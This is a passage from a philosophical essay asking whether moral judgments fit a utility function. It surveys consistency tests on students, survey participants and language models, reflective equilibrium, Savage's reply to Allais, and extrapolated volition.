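Of the 176 students, 158 never violated GARP. Another 14 had violations that a tiny change to their choices would have removed, and only three had serious violations. Andreoni and Miller therefore report that over 98 per cent made choices consistent with a utility function. Random choices would have violated GARP 78 per cent of the time with eight divisions and 95 per cent with eleven, so chance does not explain the students' consistency.

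About 43 per cent of the students fitted one of three simple functions exactly. Forty kept everything, which maximises their own payoff. Twenty-five always gave both people the same amount, which maximises the smaller payoff. Eleven gave each token to whoever would get more points from it, which maximises the total. All of these students are perfectly consistent, but they disagree about how to divide money, so they can't all be right. Passing the test is therefore no evidence that someone's moral judgments are correct.

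It may not even show what those judgments are, because a student who keeps everything may think she ought to share but not want to.

The test also assumes that more for either person is better. In an extra task, the 34 students could lower both people's payoffs together. Eight did so at least once, mostly when the stranger would have received more than they would. Four of the eight still made choices that fit a well-behaved ranking in which a stranger's gain can make things worse, but the other four did not.

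### Civilians and soldiers

Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022), in *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, asked people what they felt was morally right rather than what they would do, which brings the answers closer to a moral ranking. In the scenario, country A is certain to win a war against country B, whose rulers started it against the will of their civilians. If A uses only conventional weapons, 6 million soldiers will die, all of them conscripts. If A bombs B's cities and kills 4 million civilians, B will surrender at once and almost no soldiers will die. A can also choose an option in between, saving about six soldiers for every four civilians it kills.

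The 1,745 participants, all American adults, judged 21 scenarios of this kind. The number of soldiers at risk ranged from 2 to 7 million, and the number saved for each civilian killed ranged from 1.17 to 7. Six scenarios offered only the two extremes, and the others also offered compromises. Everyone judged each scenario twice, once in the version above and once in a version where either the civilians had supported the war or the soldiers had volunteered.

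In at least one version, 71 per cent of participants made compromise judgments, which killed some civilians to save some of the soldiers. Guzmán and colleagues then counted GARP violations, of which a person could make up to 152 in each version. These are the results for the version in which nobody was willing:

| | No violations | Seven or fewer | Median number |
|---|---|---|---|
| All participants | 71% | 94% | 0 |
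| Participants who compromised | 59% | 92% | 0 |
| Simulated people with one random slip | 39% | 76% | 1 |
| Simulated people who copy a random participant's answer each time | about 0% | 5% | 45 |
| Simulated people who choose at random | about 0% | 1% | 61 |

In the other two versions, 77 and 78 per cent of all participants had no violations.

The figure for people who compromised is the most informative, because absolutists pass the test automatically. Someone who spares every civilian in all 21 scenarios can't violate GARP, since the number of civilians spared is a utility function that fits their choices. An absolutist would therefore pass, although absolutists who refuse any risk of killing have no ordinary utility function when the options involve risk.

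Guzmán and colleagues also fitted a function to the average answers. If c is the number of civilians spared and s the number of soldiers saved, it is approximately

v = √(αc) + √((1 − α)s)

where α is the weight on civilians. The weight was 0.61 when nobody was willing, 0.49 when the civilians supported the war and 0.80 when the soldiers had volunteered. In the example with 4 million civilians and 6 million soldiers, the function is highest when A spares about 2.0 million civilians in the first case, 1.6 million in the second and 2.9 million in the third. The average participant thus gave less protection to people who had accepted the war.

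### One dilemma and a whole moral system

Between the two versions, 78 per cent of participants changed some of their judgments. Nearly half of these people had no violations in either version. Guzmán and colleagues conclude that the mind builds a temporary "rightness function" for each situation and then discards it.

A single moral system could cover both versions, because an outcome may include whether the people who died had supported the war. But a function that fits someone's judgments in one dilemma may not fit their judgments in another. Someone who gives civilians a weight of 0.61 in this war might weigh lives differently when a hospital has to choose between patients, or have no settled view about how saving lives compares with keeping a promise. The experiment also made people pick an option every time, so it can't distinguish someone with a complete ranking from someone who found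 two options incomparable and picked one anyway.

None of the scenarios involved risk, so the test checks only for an ordinal utility function. If v fits a person's judgments, so does v³, because cubing the numbers doesn't change their order. But suppose A could either save half the civilians and half the soldiers for certain, or toss a coin that will save everyone on heads and nobody on tails. Under either function, the toss has an expected value of 0.5 times the value of saving everyone. Saving half of each group has 0.71 times that value under v but 0.35 times under v³, so v ranks the certain option higher and v³ ranks the toss higher. The 21 judgments don't determine which function to use, or whether the person ranks gambles by expected utility at all. Someone who follows Buchak's theory and violates independence could pass the test with no violations.

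### Greene's objection

Guzmán and colleagues presented their results as evidence against Joshua Greene's dual-process theory of moral judgment. On Greene's theory, an emotional alarm leads people to reject harming the innocent, while slower reasoning adds up harms and benefits. Greene and Fiery Cushman had suggested that people experience the alarm as an absolute demand, which they can't weigh against other values. If so, nobody would judge it right to kill *some* of the civilians.

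Greene replied in 2023 that his theory doesn't deny that people can make compromise judgments, and he cited earlier work on how emotion and reasoning combine. In *Reply to Greene*, Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues (2023) answer that this misses their main point, that people's compromises were *consistent*. They say the work Greene cites tested only judgments about extreme options, and that no version of his theory includes a process that would keep a long series of compromises free of GARP violations.

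This is a fair complaint about Greene's theory, but Guzmán and colleagues go too far when they claim that no inflexible rule can produce compromises that respect GARP. Suppose someone always spares half the civilians and saves half the soldiers. Apart from rounding, this always maximises c × s, so they would pass the test without weighing anything. Most participants can't have followed this rule, because on average they saved a larger share of the soldiers when each civilian death saved more of them. But the rule shows that a person can make consistent compromises without calculating which option is most right.

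Whoever wins this argument, a moral system has a utility function as long as one fits its judgments.

### Language models

Seror (2025), in *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, ran a similar test on 39 language models in October 2024. Each model answered five moral questions in 161 rounds, on a scale from 0 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The questions included whether it is acceptable to withhold the truth to spare someone's feelings and whether it is acceptable to risk harming a few people to save many. The models could give any answers in the first round, but in each of the other 160 they had to pick one of 100 sets of answers that traded the questions off against each other, much as Leo's tokens traded his points against the stranger's.

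Seror compared each model's consistency with that of 1,000 sets of random choices from the same options. Seven of the 39 models passed at the 5 per cent level, meaning that at most 5 per cent of the random sets were as consistent as the model's choices. If all the models had chosen at random, about two would have passed, so some of the consistency is probably real, but the other 32 models failed.

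Even the seven were far from fully consistent. On an index where 1 means no contradictions, the lowest score among them was 0.333, while Andreoni and Miller counted anything below 0.95 as a serious failure. Seror points out that the 100 options may have left out the answers a consistent model would have chosen, which would lower the scores. One of the seven, a small Llama model, strongly disagreed with all five statements when it could answer freely, but the utility function that best fits its later choices has ideal answers near the middle of the scale.

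These models, which include versions of GPT-4 and Claude 3, are now old. Work from 2026 finds that newer models often have an orderly ranking within one set of questions, but that the ranking is fragile. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities to seven recent models' choices between pairs of outcomes involving religion, animals, countries and policy. The utilities predicted 94 per cent of the choices held back for testing, but the paper also reports a gap between these utilities and the models' behaviour.

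Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, gave GPT-5.2 and four other models pairs of short descriptions of wrongdoing and asked which was worse. Each wrong violated one of seven moral principles, such as loyalty, fairness or care for people's physical wellbeing. A full set paired each principle with every other, making 21 pairs. Every model judged 12 sets, with each pair shown in both orders at six levels of severity.

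In 36 of the 60 sets, a single ranking of the principles matched the option the model favoured in every pair. If a model had tossed a coin for each pair, this would have happened in about one set in 400. But the model gave the higher-ranked option at least 90 per cent probability in every pair in only eight sets, six of which came from GPT-5.2.

Swapping which description came first changed the ranking, or the violations, in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one case, it moved physical harm from the worst kind of wrong to the second least bad. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers over all its sets, four of the five models appeared to have a stable ranking, but for three of them the averaged ranking matched none of the individual sets. (They tested the models without letting them reason first, which might have made a difference.)

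Studies of choices that aren't moral have found similar results. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) found that twelve models ranked risky investments almost perfectly consistently. But moving an option to a different place on the list could change how much a model valued it, and adding a clearly worse third option could change how strongly the model preferred one of the first two. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) tested six models' numerical judgments about flights, apartments and hotels, such as how much a person would pay, and found large inconsistencies that no single utility function could fit.

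Wasson and colleagues note that people's moral judgments also shift with the order of the questions. That order is not a moral reason, so a ranking that changes with it doesn't express a moral system, even if some utility function fits the choices made in each order. But when participants in the war dilemma changed their answers between versions, they were mostly responding to who had accepted the war, which is a plausible moral reason.

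## Whether reflection ends in stable terminal values

Asking what form a finished moral system would take means assuming that reflection could produce one. A person trying to remove every conflict among their moral judgments might arrive at settled terminal values. But they might instead keep revising forever, or reach values that depend on where they started.

### Reflective equilibrium and the demand for coherence

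John Rawls called the end point of this kind of reflection "reflective equilibrium". A person starts with the moral judgments they feel sure of and looks for principles that would justify them. When a principle conflicts with a judgment, they change whichever they are less willing to keep, until their principles and judgments fit together. Suppose Elena believes that people should always keep their promises, but also that she ought to break a lunch date to drive an injured stranger to hospital. She will probably amend the principle. If she believes that accents are irrelevant to hiring and notices that she trusts one applicant less because of his accent, she will probably discount the feeling.

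Some philosophers want more than fit. Sayre-McCord (1985), in *Coherence and Models for Moral Theorizing*, calls a moral theory coherent if its principles never give conflicting directives, if justification links every principle to the rest, and if it answers every moral question it recognises. Utilitarianism meets all three conditions, because one principle settles everything. Coherence in this sense has nothing to do with fitting anyone's intuitions, but Sayre-McCord thinks that Rawls and Ronald Dworkin demanded it of the theories people actually use. He argues that this demand guarantees error:

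- P1: Any moral theory we develop will differ from the fully correct one.
- P2: Two different coherent theories of the same subject conflict somewhere, because each answers every question.
- Conclusion: If the correct theory is coherent, any coherent theory we develop conflicts with it.

A theory that is only consistent can avoid this by leaving some questions open. Sayre-McCord draws a comparison to physics when there was evidence for both the wave and particle theories of light. Requiring coherence would have forced physicists to choose one theory, while requiring only consistency would have let them keep both, as long as they limited them enough to remove the contradictions.

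The argument is valid, but being wrong somewhere may not matter much. A theory that gets one verdict in a million wrong is far more useful than the single rule "don't torture people for fun", even though only the first conflicts with the correct theory. The argument is stronger against someone who fills the gaps in their ranking only to get a utility function. They would be adding verdicts they have no grounds for, and some would almost certainly be wrong.

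Sayre-McCord still accepts coherence as an ideal. But a theory could satisfy his third condition with the answer that neither of two options is better and that they aren't equally good. So even a theory that is fully coherent in his sense might violate the completeness axiom.

### When a terminal value gives way

Reflection can also change values that seemed beyond argument. One person was convinced that freedom from authority was one of their terminal values and that authoritarians were wrong, probably because of a neurological fault. About two years later they had changed their mind, and even saw some beauty in following a strong leader. In the meantime they had become a consequentialist, found that a discussion group ran better when one person made the decisions, and begun to distrust the origins of their old conviction.

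Perhaps freedom was never a terminal value for them. They may have opposed authority because they thought it worked badly, or because they liked to see themselves as people who don't submit. Yudkowsky (2008) defends a general view of this kind in *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement*. He compares a person's morality to a short computer program with a very long output, which the person can be wrong about. For example, a man who thinks abortion is wrong may have false beliefs about what a fetus is aware of. Correcting them might change his instrumental values. But he may also have decided what counts as a person while confused about consciousness, in which case clearing up the confusion would change the terminal values he *states*. Or a religious upbringing he now rejects may still unconsciously influence how he weighs the arguments.

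Many values that a good argument can change were plausibly never terminal. But if this is true of every such value, terminal values are stable by definition, and nobody can identify their own until they have heard every argument.

It seems simpler to say that the person once valued freedom for its own sake and no longer does. If so, someone may have one utility function now and a different one in ten years, and reflection need not end.

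A third possibility is that people have no terminal values at all. The person who changed their mind about authority took this seriously, but one lost value is weak evidence for it. That person also noticed that people asked about their deepest values tend to name the ones that divide them from their opponents, not obvious ones such as friendship and beauty, which may be much harder to argue anyone out of.

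*Ethics is not geometry*, an essay on LessWrong, gives a better reason to doubt that people have terminal values. It describes a person's values as a network with no "true, foundational" preferences. Even in geometry, the choice of axioms is partly a matter of convenience. Given Euclid's other axioms, one can prove Pythagoras's theorem from the parallel postulate, or the postulate from the theorem. Similarly, Elena might value honesty because it supports trust, and trust partly because it makes honesty possible.

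A network like this could still have a utility function, since the theorem doesn't depend on which values support which others. The network view counts more against the idea that reflection leads to *one* system. According to *Ethics is not geometry*, the environment can push the network into many different stable configurations, including a Catholic one, a Nazi one and a modern tolerant one. People in each find their own moral answers obvious, which gives them the illusion that some underlying principle favours their configuration.

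### The same judgments in a different order

Even one person in one environment could end up with different systems. Suppose Elena has £3,000, which would save a distant child's life if she gave it to a certain charity. She starts with three judgments:

1. It isn't wrong to spend the £3,000 on a holiday instead.
2. It is wrong to let a child drown in front of her in order to keep £3,000.
3. Letting a distant child die in order to keep a sum of money is as wrong as letting a nearby child die to keep the same sum.

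Judgments 2 and 3 imply that taking the holiday is wrong, so all three can't be true. But any two of them can:

| Judgments she settles first | Judgment she then gives up | What she ends up believing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 3 | She must save the nearby child but may take the holiday |
| 2 and 3 | 1 | She must save either child |
| 1 and 3 | 2 | She needn't save either child |

Elena is surest of judgment 2, so she won't end up in the last row. But if she is about equally sure of the other two, the order in which she considers them may determine which of the first two rows she ends up in. If she begins with the holiday, she will conclude that distance matters, but if she begins with an argument about distance, she will conclude that she can't take the holiday.

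Reflective equilibrium allows her to reconsider, but by then her other judgments may have changed too. Suppose she gave up judgment 3. She might explain this by the principle that people owe more to those they meet face to face, and then use the principle to decide what her country owes to refugees. Restoring judgment 3 would now unsettle both the principle and her conclusion about refugees. If she gave up judgment 1 instead, she might start giving away much of her salary and see expensive holidays as selfish. Restoring judgment 1 would then be just as disruptive. Each system is stable, although she would have reached the other if she had started elsewhere.

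Sayre-McCord allows for something similar. He notes that more than one theory can probably justify most of a community's convictions, especially if a theory may treat some of them as mistakes. The choice between such theories then depends partly on their moral appeal. That wouldn't help Elena much, because she would find a different theory more appealing under each system.

Both of her possible systems could have a utility function. One would give a distant child's life much less weight than a nearby child's, and the other would give them equal weight. Her starting judgments therefore don't determine *which* function she ends up with. She could try both orders and accept only the verdicts that both produce. That seems sensible, but it would leave the holiday undecided and give her a set of utility functions, like Patricia's, instead of one.

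### Using the axioms to revise judgments

Elena could treat the axioms of expected utility theory as judgments like any others, which she might give up if they conflicted with something she was surer of. Or she could treat them as fixed and give up any other judgments that conflict with them. If she does the latter and reaches a consistent result, her system will have a utility function because she assumed the axioms that imply one.

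For example, if she holds independence fixed, she can't choose both plan A and plan D in the rescue case. If she holds completeness fixed, she can't leave the hospital and the cathedral unranked. The theorem then guarantees a utility function, but this is no evidence that morality requires one, because reflection supports an axiom only if it could have led her to reject it. Someone who rejected every judgment that conflicted with the Ten Commandments would end up with the Ten Commandments, and nobody would take that as evidence for them.

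Savage revised his own choices to fit an axiom when he replied to Allais. *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning* (Dietrich, Staras and Sugden, 2020) reports that Allais showed him the two choices during a lunch break at a symposium in Paris in May 1952. Savage picked the money versions of plans A and D, which his own theory forbids. He later imagined the gambles as a lottery with 100 tickets, like the rescue plans, and looked only at the 11 tickets on which his choice mattered. In both situations, the choice on those tickets was whether to swap a gift of $500,000 for a ten-in-eleven chance of $2,500,000. He preferred to keep the gift, so he reversed his second choice. He still felt drawn to his original choices, but thought he had corrected an error.

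Savage reasoned about the gambles themselves, ignoring the tickets on which his choice made no difference because that rule seemed right to him. Dietrich and colleagues point out that he didn't argue from the premise that rationality required him to obey his axiom, so it would be unfair to say that he simply imposed it.

But anyone who follows this rule will satisfy the corresponding part of the sure-thing principle, so accepting the rule means accepting much of the axiom. The table of tickets also makes it easier to overlook that one of the four gambles was certain to pay. Someone who thinks certainty matters could say that Savage reached his answer by ignoring the certainty that had swayed him at lunch. His reflection is evidence for the axiom only to the extent that his rule still seems right to someone who keeps that certainty clearly in mind.

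The axiom also didn't determine which choice Savage should change. He could have become consistent by taking the risk in the first situation instead. Savage illustrated his idea of an error with a man buying a car for $2,134.56, who is tempted to add a radio for another $93.85 because the difference looks trifling. The man then reflects that he wouldn't pay $93.85 for a radio if he already had the car, and decides he was making a mistake. But he could equally have decided that he had been too reluctant to spend money on radios. Dietrich and colleagues note that Savage never explains what makes one comparison correct and the other an error.

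Other people have reflected on the same kind of choice and kept their original answers. In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave 29 people a version of Allais's problem, showed each person an argument against their choice, and asked them to choose again. Violating the axiom was still the most common pattern. In a later repeat, 147 people chose between gambles for real money. Of the 60 who had violated the axiom, 32 obeyed it after reading Savage's argument. Of the 87 who had obeyed it, 33 violated it after reading Allais's, so the total number of violations went from 60 to 61.

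In 2022, Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck got results more favourable to Savage by asking people about the axiom first. Of the 83 per cent who wanted their choices to obey it, three quarters then violated it. When these people saw the conflict, 34 per cent changed their choices, 16 per cent gave up the axiom and the rest did neither. So people who resolved the conflict favoured the axiom by about two to one.

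These experiments involved brief reflection about money, so we can't infer from them where years of moral reflection would lead. Some of the people who kept violating the independence axiom may have misunderstood the argument for it. Still, the results give little reason to assume that everyone who thinks carefully about the axiom will accept it.

### Constructing one utility function for a person

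Some researchers have looked for ways to work out a person's values for them. In 2004, Yudkowsky proposed that a powerful AI should act on people's extrapolated volition, which is roughly what they would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. He meant this for humanity as a whole, but the idea also applies to one person. Stuart Armstrong later proposed weighting a person's many partial preferences and combining them into a utility function, using the person's preferences about their own preferences to help settle conflicts.

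These methods might correct mistakes that people can't find for themselves, such as the hidden influence of a rejected upbringing. But someone has to decide how the correction works, including the order in which people learn things. Elena's extrapolated values may depend on whether she hears about holidays or distance first. The philosopher Richard Chappell, replying to *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement*, raised the problem of people who ignore good arguments. If we define a man's morality as what he would believe after hearing all the facts and arguments, we can't correct errors he would stubbornly keep. We would need a standard of good reasoning that doesn't come from his own reactions.

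A person's values are also hard to separate from their mistakes. *Ethics is not geometry* tells a story, possibly untrue, about a psychology professor who paced while he lectured. His students looked interested when he moved left and bored when he moved right. By the end of term he was giving his whole lecture from the front left corner, without realising that his habits had changed. His behaviour is consistent with valuing that corner, valuing attention, or merely having formed a habit.

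The essay's other examples involve evolution. Sexual desire evolved because it led to children, yet most people don't think couples who use contraception are mistaken about what they want. By the same standard, a love of sugar is a genuine value and not just an outdated guide to nutrition. The essay concludes that we have no consistent way to separate values from biases, so there is no single true set of values to extract.

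That conclusion seems too strong, because people's wishes about their own desires can settle some of these cases. Many people wish they craved sugar less, while few people who use contraception wish they wanted children every time they had sex. Armstrong's method can use such wishes, but they can also conflict and change. The person who once hated authority might have wanted any extrapolation of their values to protect that hatred, and two years later they might have wanted it removed. Their earlier wishes could therefore lead to a different utility function than their later ones.

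A synthesised utility function could still be a useful summary of what someone cares about, even if other summaries would be equally faithful. But a method designed to produce one utility function will produce one even from values with gaps or absolute prohibitions, so its success would not show that the person's moral system already had that form.
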